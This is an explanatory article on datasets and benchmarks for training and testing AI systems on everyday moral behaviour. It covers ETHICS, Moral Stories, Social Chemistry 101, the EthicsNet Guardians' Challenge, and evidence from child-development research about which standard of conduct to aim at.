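# Datasets and benchmarks for teaching AI systems ordinary moral behaviour

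## What the data look like and what they are for

A dataset of ordinary moral behaviour contains short descriptions of everyday situations, actions a person might take in each, and a moral judgement of each action. Researchers use these datasets to train AI systems to behave decently in everyday life and to test how much they have learned. Many entries describe prosocial actions, which help or show consideration for other people, such as sharing, comforting someone or returning lost property. Others describe the corresponding failures, such as keeping something another person has dropped.

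The wider field is machine ethics, which Allen, Wallach and Smit described in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) as an attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Much of its literature is about dilemmas, such as whether to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan argue in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that people who think of bringing machines into daily life usually have plainer worries, such as whether a household robot will drop its task to stop a child falling downstairs, or whether a chatbot will produce hate speech.

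### A dropped wallet as a data record

Suppose a passer-by sees a stranger drop a wallet. A dataset could hold the case like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | A wallet falls from a woman's coat pocket on a busy pavement. She walks on without noticing. A passer-by sees it fall. |
| Good action | The passer-by picks up the wallet, calls after the woman and hands it to her. |
| Label | Acceptable |
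| Bad action | The passer-by picks up the wallet, waits until the woman has turned the corner and keeps it. |
| Label | Unacceptable |
| Reason | The wallet is still hers, she is near enough to hear, and people expect anyone who sees such a loss to speak up. |

The label is the verdict on an action. The annotator is the person, or in some projects the language model, that supplies it. The reason refers to a norm, which is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given kind of situation.

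The layout simplifies that of *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 12,000 short narratives. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. Both actions must fulfil the same intention. For example, if the passer-by wants to catch a bus, he can hand over the wallet as he hurries past the woman, or pocket it and run. He catches the bus either way, so the two actions differ only in whether he follows the norm.

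The bad action ends in "keeps it" rather than "steals it" because a verb that already contains the verdict would let a model find the label without using the situation. Emelin and colleagues told their writers to avoid morally charged words such as "steal". The situation also has to contain everything that bears on the verdict. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explicitly assumed this for ETHICS, their dataset of more than 130,000 examples, and they also assumed normal circumstances. If the woman had just thrown an empty wallet at a bin and missed, the labels would change, but an annotator could know that only if the record included it.

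### Training, fine-tuning and the test set

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. This first stage of training, called pre-training, sets the values of millions or billions of internal numbers. After pre-training, the model can already produce plausible sentences about wallets and their owners. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

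Fine-tuning on the wallet record works roughly as follows. The training program gives the model the situation and the bad action, and the model returns a probability, perhaps 0.40, that the action is unacceptable. Since the label is "unacceptable", the right output would have been 1, so the program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that would have raised the 0.40. It then moves on to the next example, and usually goes through the whole set several times. Hendrycks and colleagues considered even their 130,000 examples too few to give a model ethical knowledge. They expected that knowledge to come from pre-training and meant the examples to measure it.

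Fine-tuning teaches the model regularities that connect features of the text with labels. It might learn that keeping something is unacceptable when its owner is within reach, which would also apply to an umbrella on a train. Or it might learn that any action involving a wallet on the ground is unacceptable, which would mislabel the good action in the same record. Both rules could fit a carelessly built dataset, and nothing in the training procedure favours the one the builder intended.

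Emelin and colleagues found a clear case of this. Their model had to say whether an action was moral, and they tested it on stories whose norms were unlike those in training. It was right 84% of the time when given only the action, 92% when also given the norm, and 93% when given the norm, situation and intention. Adding the consequence to all of these raised accuracy to 99%, but accuracy was still 98 to 99% when the model received only the action and its consequence. The stories' writers had tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so the model could answer correctly from the tone of the ending, without moral understanding.

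Researchers therefore hold some examples back. The model learns from the training set and is then tested on the test set, which is kept out of training because a correct answer about the wallet record proves little if the model was trained on that record. Many projects also keep a development set for choosing settings while the model is being developed. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which others can use to compare their own systems.

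Dividing the data at random often makes the test too easy. If the training set contains a dropped wallet and the test set a dropped purse, the model barely needs to generalise. To get the stricter figures above, Emelin and colleagues sorted their norms into 1,000 clusters and reserved the most isolated clusters for development and testing. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second, harder test set. They trained two small models on part of the data, ran them on the rest, repeated this with different divisions, and kept the examples those models got most badly wrong. On short and long scenarios of everyday morality, where guessing would score 50%, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model scored 90.4% on the ordinary test set and 63.4% on the hard one.

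A smaller model, BERT-base, fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing, probably because of how the hard set was built. The two models used to filter it were compact relatives of BERT and RoBERTa, so the set consists of examples that family tends to get wrong. The hard score is therefore not a clean estimate of ability either, but it does suggest that part of the 90.4% rested on surface cues. These models date from 2020 or earlier, and their scores are now useful mainly as a lesson in how to read a test score.

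### Judging, comparing and acting

A builder can turn the wallet record into different exercises. The simplest is moral judgement, in which the model receives the situation and one action and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Most of ETHICS works this way.

Comparison asks which of several actions is better. Here the model gives every action a score, U, and training pushes the scores into the order that annotators chose:

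U(hands it back) > U(leaves it on the ground) > U(keeps it)

The data record only the order of each pair, not how much better it is to return the wallet than to leave it lying, and the test score is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method to pleasantness, not to rightness; one of their pairs ranks biting into a sour apple above biting into a laundry pod. The same calculation works for ranking conduct. Comparison can also be easier for annotators, since one who could not say whether leaving the wallet on the ground is "acceptable" may have no trouble placing it between the other two.

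Moral conduct is what a system does when it has to act itself. Dennis and colleagues illustrate how this differs from moral judgement with a chatbot whose user asks it to make pornography from a photograph of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses although it could have produced the image. Dennis and colleagues find that benchmarks for language models have mostly measured judgement, and that their builders rarely state which ability they intend to measure.

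There is some evidence that judging an action and producing one are separate abilities. Emelin and colleagues gave one model the norm, the situation and the intention and asked it to judge an action. It scored the 93% reported above. They gave another model the same information and asked it to write the good action. Human raters scored 200 of the generated actions, good and bad, and the good ones averaged 0.69 for keeping to the norm. Chaining several specialised models together raised this to 0.92. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and the models are old, but producing a good action was clearly the harder task.

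Acting decently takes more than writing a sentence about a decent action. The wallet record supplies both options, whereas a real passer-by has to notice the wallet and realise that calling out is possible. Dennis and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty for test scenarios, because a machine must arrive at the options before it can weigh them. They add that the right act for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same situation. A security robot that chases a woman down the street to return her wallet might well frighten her. Nearly all the records describe people, so a builder who wants them to guide a machine's conduct has to assume that the verdicts also apply to machines, and should check the cases where they might not.

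### What people think and what is right

The label "unacceptable" in the wallet record could mean that most people who read the case disapproved, which would make the data descriptive. It could instead mean that keeping the wallet is wrong and that a system should treat it as wrong, which would make the data normative. David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" applies here, because no number of disapproving annotators can by itself show that keeping the wallet is wrong.

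Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own opinions and the builder keeps the differences. Under the prescriptive paradigm, annotators set their opinions aside and apply one belief, which the builder has written down as guidelines. In a dataset about lost wallets, the descriptive question might be "Would you think badly of someone who did this?" and the prescriptive one "Does this break the rule on lost property in the guidelines?"

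To show the effect, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who answered for themselves agreed on average 73.9% of the time, and those with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group, given the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech but no further guidance, agreed only 72.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. So asking annotators to apply criteria achieves little unless the criteria are spelled out. The experiment covers one contentious subject, and people would probably differ less over what to do with a stranger's wallet.

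High agreement in the group with guidelines means that its members applied the same belief, which could still be bad. Any moral authority a prescriptive dataset has comes from whoever wrote the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider both paradigms legitimate. They criticize datasets whose builders never chose between them, because these datasets neither record the range of opinion nor apply one view consistently.

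Dataset builders do not always distinguish the two meanings. Emelin and colleagues state that they study descriptive morality, people's judgements under an implicit code. Hendrycks and colleagues at first presented their everyday scenarios as a test of what *should* be, yet they kept a short scenario only if at least four of five workers agreed on the label, so the labels record what workers judged. In the first abstract of *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, they wrote that models have a "promising but incomplete understanding of basic ethical knowledge", and in a later version they described an incomplete "ability to predict basic human ethical judgements". The later wording fits the labels better, because a model trained on them learns to predict approval. Anyone who uses that model to steer a system also assumes that the system ought to do what these annotators approve of. Few people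 would object to that assumption in the case of the wallet.

### Why examples and not written rules

Designers can write a rule such as "return lost property" into the system. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, calls this the top-down approach. It starts from rules, standards or theories, such as the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. In the bottom-up approach, the system learns from experience which conduct earns praise, without being given the rules.

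A rule about lost property soon needs amending. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that taking a penny from the street is usually acceptable, while taking cash from a wallet on the street is not. The rule therefore needs a clause about value, or about whether anyone could trace the owner, and further clauses for wallets in bins and at crime scenes. There are a great many such norms, and they are largely unstated. Emelin and colleagues write of "unspoken rules of conduct", which people follow without having seen them listed. Engineers do well with precisely specified tasks, as Allen and colleagues remark, but nobody has a clear specification for moral behaviour. Examples are easier to write than rules, because someone who could not draft the complete rule on lost property can still tell that a particular passer-by should have called out to the owner.

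Anybody can read a written rule and dispute it, which Röttger and colleagues count among the main advantages of explicit guidelines, whereas the regularities a model learns from examples are hard to inspect. Teaching by example also tends to require written rules, because a builder who wants consistent labels has to write guidelines for the annotators. These can grow very long; the ones for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Wallach expected that designers would have to combine both approaches.

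The idea of educating a machine is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950) proposed building a "child machine", a program that simulates a child's mind, and giving it "an appropriate course of education". He had already tried teaching with rewards and punishments, the "pleasure" and "pain" signals that Proudfoot (2017) describes. He saw that a pupil who receives only these signals can learn no more than their number allows, so the teacher also needs a language. Wallach (2007) noted that machine learning had seen little use on questions of moral development, and in 2009 Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* discussed childhood development as one model for bottom-up learning. Watson's *How would you teach AI to be kind?* (2018) called for an ethical counterpart to ImageNet, the picture collection that had sped up machine vision. In 2020 and 2021 several groups released large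 text datasets, including ETHICS and Moral Stories. Developers now routinely fine-tune chatbots on written examples of good answers and on pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other.

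## Choosing the level of conduct to aim at

Anyone building a dataset of decent behaviour has to choose a standard, meaning the level of conduct a system should meet. Most other choices depend on this standard, including which situations belong in the data, who is qualified to label them, and what a system has to do to pass. For example, the dataset needs to cover tax returns and medical consent if the system should behave like a conscientious adult, but not if it only needs to behave as well as a polite five-year-old.

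EthicsNet, a small non-profit, chose the conduct of a polite child as its standard. Its history shows why that standard is attractive and how hard it is to turn into data.

### The Guardians' Challenge

EthicsNet (2018) announced a public competition, the Guardians' Challenge, in June 2018. Nell Watson, its founding chair, said that machines could learn to be friendly and kind "just like well-raised children" but needed a "storybook" to learn from. At this stage she wanted advice on how to design the collection, rather than the stories themselves, because she saw many possible designs and expected a good number of them to fail. Other researchers later made a dataset from something close to a literal storybook, the children's comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*.

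Watson took ImageNet as her model. It had given researchers both training pictures and a common measure of their progress, and she hoped that a dataset of prosocial behaviour would do the same for machine ethics. Without one, she wrote, all discussion of the subject remained "purely academic". In the Irish Tech News interview *Nell Watson on Artificial and Ethical Intelligence*, she gave a reason no such dataset existed: most people recognise prosocial behaviour when they see it but have trouble putting it into words.

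Watson set the standard in one line of the brief. She wanted enough "good-enough examples" to teach machines to behave like "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". She also wanted it to be quick and simple for contributors to supply their intuitions, so that as many people as possible could take part. The dataset was to include both good and bad behaviour but focus on the good.

That last preference creates a technical problem. If nine records in ten describe good actions, a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 90% without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. A builder who shares Watson's preference can avoid this by balancing the labels in the test set, or by pairing each good action with a bad one and spending more effort on the variety of the good ones.

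One entrant's working notes contain three sample rules, in wording that seems to be EthicsNet's own:

- Staring at people is not nice.
- Anyone who sees litter, and is not busy with something urgent, should put it in a bin.
- Anyone who sees a person accidentally drop something, such as a wallet, should alert the owner and return it.

A disclaimer in the same notes says the dataset is meant only to describe nice, polite and socially welcome behaviour, especially the kinds that are more or less universal, and not to answer difficult philosophical questions. Neither the rules nor the disclaimer appears in the challenge's overview or guidelines, so the attribution to EthicsNet is only probable, though both fit the stated standard closely. Even at this level, two of the three rules carry a condition ("not busy with something urgent", "accidentally"), and a system has to work out from the situation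 whether the condition holds.

The competition ran for eight weeks and offered up to $10,000, split between at most five winners. Entrants needed no qualifications. The judges, who included experts in AI, philosophy, machine ethics and cognitive science, awarded points as follows:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Viability, including whether a small non-profit could afford it | 30 |
| Innovativeness | 20 |
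| Quality of the reasoning | 20 |
| Practicality of implementation | 20 |
| Suitability for several cultures | 10 |

The challenge page lists 176 teams, but three days before the deadline Watson reported that almost 20 had submitted entries. On 2 September 2018 Watson announced that G Gordon Worley had come first, followed by Ovidiu Dobre, Wu Steven and Adam Bostock, with SK Lim as "Honorable Contender". All five shared the prize money, with larger shares for higher places. Worley and Lim had argued against the dataset described in the brief.

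### Worley: norms come from acting and being corrected

Worley's *A developmentally-situated approach to teaching normative behavior to AI* starts from how people learn norms. Children learn what to do in particular situations, such as holding hands when crossing the street, usually without noticing that these involve ethical questions. They learn general principles much later. Children also learn by acting, seeing how others react and adjusting, whereas a learner given a labelled dataset only observes what other people did.

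Worley added that the right lesson depends on the learner's stage of development, and here he relied on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas, the best known of which is whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford in order to save his dying wife. He scored the reasons people gave and ignored which side they took. From the answers he built a sequence of six stages in three levels:

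| Level | Stage | Typical reason for acting well |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | To avoid punishment |
| | 2 | To get something in return |
| Conventional | 3 | To be a good person in the eyes of others |
| | 4 | To uphold law and social order |
| Postconventional | 5 | To respect rights and agreements that a society could accept |
| | 6 | To follow universal principles |

Kohlberg placed most young children at the preconventional level. Researchers have since given language models moral dilemmas like Kohlberg's and assigned them stages too. Worley also cited Michael Commons, who extends developmental theories to non-human beings, and concluded that AI systems would probably develop in a similar way.

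Worley therefore proposed a way of producing data instead of a fixed dataset. An AI system would do a job people already value, such as being a voice assistant, and its users would tell it when they liked what it did or would have preferred something else. He insisted that the teaching be a by-product of this use. Supplying ethical information should not be the user's main task, as it would be in a system modelled on reCAPTCHA, the website test that has people transcribe words for a computer. The assistant would also have to signal its level of development, so that people would correct it as they would a child or an adult, as appropriate.

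Worley admitted that learning would go at human speed, that EthicsNet would need partnerships with large AI companies, and that users from different cultures would give contradictory feedback. It is a little surprising that the proposal won a contest that gave the most points for viability on a small budget.

The argument is weakest in moving from "every known learner of norms learns this way" to "machines must". Worley presented this step as a cautious assumption and allowed that other approaches might work. Language models have since weakened it, because they learn a great deal about norms from text. But the evidence for this comes mostly from tests of moral judgement, whereas Worley was concerned with conduct. Developers also train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers, which is closer to his proposal than to learning from a storybook.

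A system that learned only from its users' likes and dislikes could become very considerate towards them and nobody else. Parents correct a child for how it treats other people, but a user has little reason to object if an assistant jumps a queue or misleads a shop on the user's behalf. Worley also assumed a system that already has a motive to discover norms, and his proposal does not cover how to build one.

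He remarks that adults simplify when they teach children, which matters even to a builder who keeps the fixed dataset. For example, adults tell a child never to hit another child, though they would excuse a blow in self-defence. Some labels that are right for a child-level dataset are therefore wrong for an adult-level one. If a builder later merges the two, the result will contain contradictions unless the builder marks each record with the level its verdict applies to.

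### EmpathyNet: the worry about a spam filter

*EmpathyNet*, by Lim Swee Kiat of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, attributes ImageNet's success to its size, the agreement among its annotators, its narrow scope, a simple measure of success and its usefulness for other tasks. Lim thought agreement would be the hardest of these to achieve for ethics. People seldom argue about whether a picture shows a dog, but if annotators disagree about the right answers to ethical questions, an accuracy score means little.

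Lim then sketched the easiest way he could think of to build a text dataset and explained why he rejected it. A program would collect post titles from Reddit. Titles from uplifting news forums would count as ethical, those from a forum for unethical life tips as unethical, and those from a pun forum as neutral. A model could learn to sort such titles very well, Lim wrote, and still be no more than a text classifier, like a spam filter applied to a different subject. He imagined replacing every word in the dataset with another, so that "help" always became "giraffe". The model would do equally well, although the sentences no longer described anything good or bad.

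The thought experiment works against a model trained from scratch on this dataset alone. It works less well against a pre-trained model, which has already learned many associations between "help" and other words. Swapping the words would make those associations useless, so the model's score should fall. Pre-trained models were only just coming into use when Lim wrote, and he cited early examples.

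His underlying worry has held up better, since happy endings in Moral Stories gave away the answer. The labels in the Reddit design record where someone posted a title rather than what anyone thought of the act. This would make such shortcuts even easier, because a model could tell cheerful news from puns by style alone.

Lim also considered a computer game like *The Sims*, with the machine controlling a character. This would at least test how the machine acts. But the machine would need a score showing how well it is behaving, and the dataset was supposed to solve the problem of how to define that score.

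Lim proposed instead a dataset of social cues, made up of short film clips with facial expressions, sound and dialogue. The model would name the emotion, match a face to the right voice, or generate one cue from another. A filter would obscure the words but preserve the tone and speed of the speech. Lim reasoned that children and dogs learn what is welcome from people's reactions, so a machine that could recognise annoyance on the face of someone it had bumped into would have a signal to learn from. Annotators would also agree more easily that a face looks angry than that an action is wrong.

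The dataset achieves this agreement by leaving out right and wrong. A confidence trickster can read faces well and still behave badly. Lim acknowledged that his tasks test only the outward signs of empathy, and argued that people have only outward signs to go on with pets, too. That may be enough for companionship, but for conduct, somebody still has to decide what the machine should do once it has recognised that a person is upset. Sometimes the person is upset because the machine was right to refuse them something. Lim's own sample clip, which showed the Joker from *The Dark Knight* laughing and announcing that he doesn't want to kill someone, had a similar problem, and Lim remarked on the irony of putting the Joker in an ethics dataset.

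Another entry stayed closer to the brief and proposed that each record list, besides the action and its label, the machine's abilities to sense and move, the cultural context, and a "social stress level" estimated from the news. The stress level looks hard to measure. Listing the machine's abilities addresses a real omission, because an act that is kind from a child may be impossible for a smart speaker.

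### What became of the project

EthicsNet later released a Chrome extension that let people annotate material they came across online. In the extension's listing, EthicsNet still took ImageNet as its model but now described a *range* of datasets for many cultures, opinions and creeds, arguing that prosocial behaviour varies with time and place. The listing shows four users and a last update in April 2022.

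Hack4Impact UIUC, a student group that rebuilt the software for EthicsNet, attributed the low use to the unclear purpose and process of annotating, which left people unmotivated to finish. The extension gave people nothing to do except annotate. Worley had warned against this arrangement in 2018, when he argued that ethical feedback should come out of some activity that people already care about.

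The students rewrote the annotation questions and added a second tool. A user answers a questionnaire about moral issues, and the software turns the answers into a "token" that places the user on scales such as utilitarianism versus deontology (roughly, judging acts by their results or by duties) and hierarchy versus egalitarianism. The user could then pass the token to a chatbot. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes a related prototype, Creed.Space, which adjusts an AI system's behaviour to sets of values its user chooses.

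This standard differs from the one in the challenge. In 2018 EthicsNet wanted behaviour that nearly everybody would welcome from a child, which does not require a position on utilitarianism. The questionnaire covers the matters that the disclaimer had set aside. Hack4Impact UIUC describes the annotations and tokens as material for EthicsNet's continuing research, but EthicsNet does not appear to have published a dataset of prosocial behaviour.

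### How well do young children behave?

Developmental psychologists have shown that the level of conduct meant by "a well-raised young child" depends on the child's age and on the kind of kindness in question.

Children start helping others at an early age. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 toddlers aged 18 months. In one task, an adult either dropped a marker by accident and reached for it without success, or threw it on the floor on purpose. The toddlers tended to hand it back only when he seemed to want it. Across ten tasks, 22 of the 24 helped at least once, without being asked or rewarded. This behaviour is close to the sample rule about dropped wallets, including its condition that the wallet be dropped "accidentally".

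Other kinds of help develop later. *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior* (Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell, 2010) compared children of 18 and 30 months. The 18-month-olds helped an adult complete an action fairly readily but needed many more hints when the adult was cold or sad. The 30-month-olds responded better to feelings, but both groups found it hardest to give up something of their own. *Development of Concern for Others* (Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, 1992), which drew on mothers' records and researchers' observations, reports that comforting does appear in the second year, at least in simple forms such as a pat or a hug.

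The child standard looks weakest on sharing. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children between three and eight some stickers to divide. All the age groups said they should share equally, but the younger children predicted that they would keep more for themselves, and they kept most of the stickers. Children gave away roughly half only at about seven or eight. A four-year-old can therefore pass a test of moral judgement on sharing and fail the corresponding test of conduct, so a dataset builder must decide whether the standard is how children behave or how they know they should behave, because the two will produce different data.

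Preschool children also have reasons for their verdicts. Eisenberg-Berg and Hand (1979) told four- and five-year-olds stories in which helping someone would cost the main character something. The children mostly talked about what the other person needed or what the character would gain or lose. They seldom mentioned punishment or authority, the reasons Kohlberg's first stage would lead one to expect. Smetana (1981) found that preschoolers thought hitting another child was wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that many matters of nursery order depended on the rules. Kohlberg based his stages on interviews about difficult and unfamiliar dilemmas, so they probably underrate what small children understand about familiar ones.

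Children also infer norms too readily. Schmidt and colleagues (2016), whom Worley cites, found that three-year-olds who saw an adult perform a single action, with no sign that it was a rule, often concluded that it was the right way to do things. Some protested when a puppet did it differently. Worley notes that, in machine learning terms, the children overfit by drawing a general rule from too little evidence. An adult can laugh and explain the mistake to a child, but a system that drew norms from single examples and enforced them on its users would be tiresome at best.

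The evidence that infants prefer kindness before they can speak is mixed. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a character struggling up a hill, one figure that pushed it up and another that pushed it down. When offered the two figures, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium later repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen et al., 2025) reports the results for 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the helping scene, 49.3% chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. The preference may be weaker than the first study suggested, appear later, or not exist.

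The failed replication removes one argument for expecting decency to need only a little prompting. It does not weaken the child standard, which concerns children someone has raised. The studies suggest that a builder should specify both an age and a domain, since a toddler can return dropped objects but fair sharing would take a child of about eight.

### What the child standard buys and what it assumes

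The greatest advantage of aiming at ordinary conduct is that people tend to agree about it. Almost any adult can say whether a child who returned a wallet behaved well, so the builder can use many ordinary annotators and expect them mostly to agree. The records can be short because the verdict depends on little background. The results are also easy to check, since a parent with no knowledge of AI can read a hundred test items and see which answers are wrong, which is not true of a benchmark in medical ethics.

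Agreement is weaker across cultures. Everyday norms differ between societies, partly depending on how much weight people give to individuals' welfare and how much to social order. For example, people tolerate staring in some places and resent it in others. The standard for a "well-raised" child also comes from the adults around that child. In practice, an annotator will ask "Would I be pleased if my child did this?", so the builder has to know which community's standards the annotators are applying.

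The dog in Watson's phrase sets a different target. A friendly dog greets people and does not bite, but it cannot say whether an action is acceptable, which is all that most text datasets test. Philosophers disagree about whether animals can act for moral reasons, a central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity*. A builder who would be satisfied with the dog's level of conduct wants reliable behaviour and can ignore the reasons behind it, while one who wants the child's presumably hopes for some moral competence, meaning that the system does the right thing because of what makes it right.

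Four assumptions about the child carry over badly to a machine.

The three sample rules assume a body. Two need hands and the third needs eyes, so a builder has to translate them for a chatbot. The chatbot's equivalent of staring might be asking for personal details that the task does not require. The translation can go wrong. For example, a program that treated unused files on a shared disk as litter might delete somebody's only copy of a thesis.

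The toddlers who handed back the marker seem to have cared about helping, or at least enjoyed it. A list of approved actions does not supply that motive. Watson's brief and Lim's proposal deal with outward behaviour, and Worley assumed the motive.

*Supervision.* Parents accept a child's mistakes because an adult is usually there to notice and correct them. The child standard in effect assumes this supervision, which a system working unattended overnight does not have.

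A five-year-old has little power, so a lie from one misleads only a few people. A system that answers millions of messages can mislead a very large number with the same lie, and one with access to a bank account can do harm that rules for children don't cover, because children don't get the opportunity. Keeping confidences, declaring a conflict of interest and refusing an improper order are also ordinary decencies, but they belong to adult life.

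The child standard is a sensible minimum for everyday manners, but on its own it would leave out most of the situations in which a system with real authority could do damage.

### Three alternatives

The most common alternative is the consensus of ordinary adults, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS. This standard keeps much of the agreement that makes the child standard attractive, and it also covers work, money, promises and friendship. But the builder has to specify which adults, because a verdict that four in five annotators share in one country may be a minority view in another, or in the same country forty years later.

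Critics of systems trained on pooled opinion object more fundamentally that ethics develops through argument and dissent from accepted norms, and that an average of present opinion cannot replace that process. They are surely right about slavery, on which dissenters were right for long periods while average opinion was wrong. The objection is much weaker for everyday questions such as whether to return a dropped wallet. Consensus in what people say can also differ from consensus in what they do. Lim gives the example of jaywalking, which people do constantly even when they call it wrong, so a dataset of what adults say would label it differently from a dataset of what they do.

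A builder could instead start from a short list of rules. The philosopher Bernard Gert, in *Common Morality* (2004), held that thoughtful people everywhere already accept ten. Five forbid particular harms: killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving of freedom and depriving of pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty, meaning the requirements of their job or position.

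Gert thought that breaking a moral rule is sometimes justified. To decide whether it is, a person first describes the case by its morally relevant features, such as the harms involved and whether the victim has consented. The person then asks whether they could accept everyone knowing that such violations are allowed in cases of that kind. Lying to get out of a difficult meeting fails this test, because nobody could rely on an excuse if everyone knew that such lies were allowed. A dataset based on Gert's account would need to record whether each action breaks a rule and, if so, whether the violation is justified.

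The rules suit a powerful system better than nursery manners do because they cover deception and harm directly. However, they suit EthicsNet's purpose badly because they do not require most prosocial actions. A passer-by who pockets the wallet breaks a rule, but one who sees it fall and walks on generally does not. Gert put positive help under moral *ideals*, which morality encourages but does not require, because people can always refrain from cheating others but cannot always help everyone. Annotators with only the ten rules for guidance would have to mark returning the wallet and ignoring it as equally acceptable.

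The last candidate is the expert ethicist. Ethicists know the distinctions, can give reasons and are used to checking that their verdicts on different cases are consistent. Some builders prefer to derive the features of their data from ethical theory, because they think that what a model learns from ordinary data is biased and out of line with the practice of applied ethics. But experts are few and expensive. They also disagree about ethical theory, so a panel of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would produce different labels from a panel of Kantians.

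Some studies have examined whether professional ethicists behave better than other people, and the results are mostly discouraging. Observers at meetings of the American Philosophical Association recorded whether audiences talked during talks, let doors slam and left rubbish behind. Audiences at ethics sessions were no more courteous than other audiences, although those at environmental ethics sessions left less rubbish. A survey of more than 400 German-speaking professors found that on most topics ethicists did not even express stricter views than their colleagues, and professors from outside philosophy tended to be the strictest.

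These results suggest that skill in moral argument does little to improve everyday manners, so paying ethicists to label simple cases, such as a dropped wallet, would be a waste. The results don't show that ethicists judge difficult cases poorly, and their help is more useful where ordinary annotators disagree or where the builder needs to write down why a label is right.

A builder can combine standards. For an assistant that can send messages and spend money, a reasonable plan would be to use child-level records for basic consideration towards others, adult annotators for situations at work and in business, and Gert's list to check coverage, such as whether the data contain any examples of deception or broken promises. The builder would still have to record which standard each label follows, since the same act can get different verdicts under different standards. The table lists what each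 standard requires.

| Standard | Situations to collect | Who can label them | What each label must record | What the data will tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-raised child | Everyday encounters, translated to fit what the machine can do | Most adults from the culture concerned | The verdict, the age or level it applies to, and the culture | Money, authority, confidential information, harm on a large scale |
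| Consensus of ordinary adults | Home, work, friendship, business | Several annotators for each item, from a stated population | The share who approve, with place and date | Mistakes that the whole population makes; split cases, if the builder discards them |
| Common moral rules | Violations with and without a good reason, and acts that narrowly avoid being violations | Annotators trained on written guidelines | The rule, the relevant facts, and whether the violation is justified | Help that nobody is obliged to give |
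| Expert ethicist | Cases in which good reasons conflict | Ethicists from more than one school | The verdict, the reasons, and the theory behind them | Ordinary manners, and large numbers of examples |

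## Collecting everyday situations and actions

After choosing a standard, a builder needs situations and actions. These come mainly from people's own accounts on internet forums and in letters to advice columns, scenarios that paid workers write to order, and text that language models generate. Most methods for turning this material into records come from three datasets from 2020: Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and the everyday part of ETHICS. Builders of newer datasets, many of them for robots, have adapted these methods to images and video.

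Everyday situations can come from forums, paid workers or language models, and each source would give a different version of a case such as finding a dropped wallet. On a forum, the wallet might belong to a flatmate who owes the finder rent, a complication that few people would invent. But the case appears there only if somebody was unsure or argued about it. Paid workers write the plain version on request and in the right format, but without guidance, many workers will write about the same few things. A language model can produce thousands of versions overnight, along with situations that hardly anyone has recorded, such as a robot finding a wallet in a hotel lobby. Somebody then has to check that they make sense, and the model may keep producing whatever was common in its training text.

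### Social Chemistry 101: situations first, then rules

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, wanted to catalogue the unstated norms behind everyday events. They began with 104,000 situations, each a single sentence:

| Source | Situations | What it mostly brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Post titles from the Reddit forum r/confessions | 32,000 | Things people feel guilty about or have hidden |
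| Post titles from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong | 30,000 | Disputes with a particular person |
| Sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short stories | 30,000 | Ordinary events, often with no moral question |
| Titles from the archive of the Dear Abby advice column | 12,000 | Trouble with family, partners and neighbours |

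Workers read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. A rule of thumb consists of an action and a judgement of it, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Workers were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply to other situations. "It is rude to be selfish" was acceptable, but a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific. Workers were also told not to pad their lists by restating a rule in reverse, for example by writing both that sharing is good and that not sharing is bad. They wrote 292,000 rules averaging ten words, of which 260,000 are unique.

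Rules about the same situation can support different judgments. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four: injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. Some of these concern the narrator and others the friend. Workers therefore marked every phrase in a situation that referred to a person, and later recorded which person each rule applied to.

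In the last step, a worker picked out the action in each rule and filled in a form covering 12 attributes, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree, whether it is legal, and how much social pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. Some rules went to several workers, so the dataset has 365,000 completed forms.

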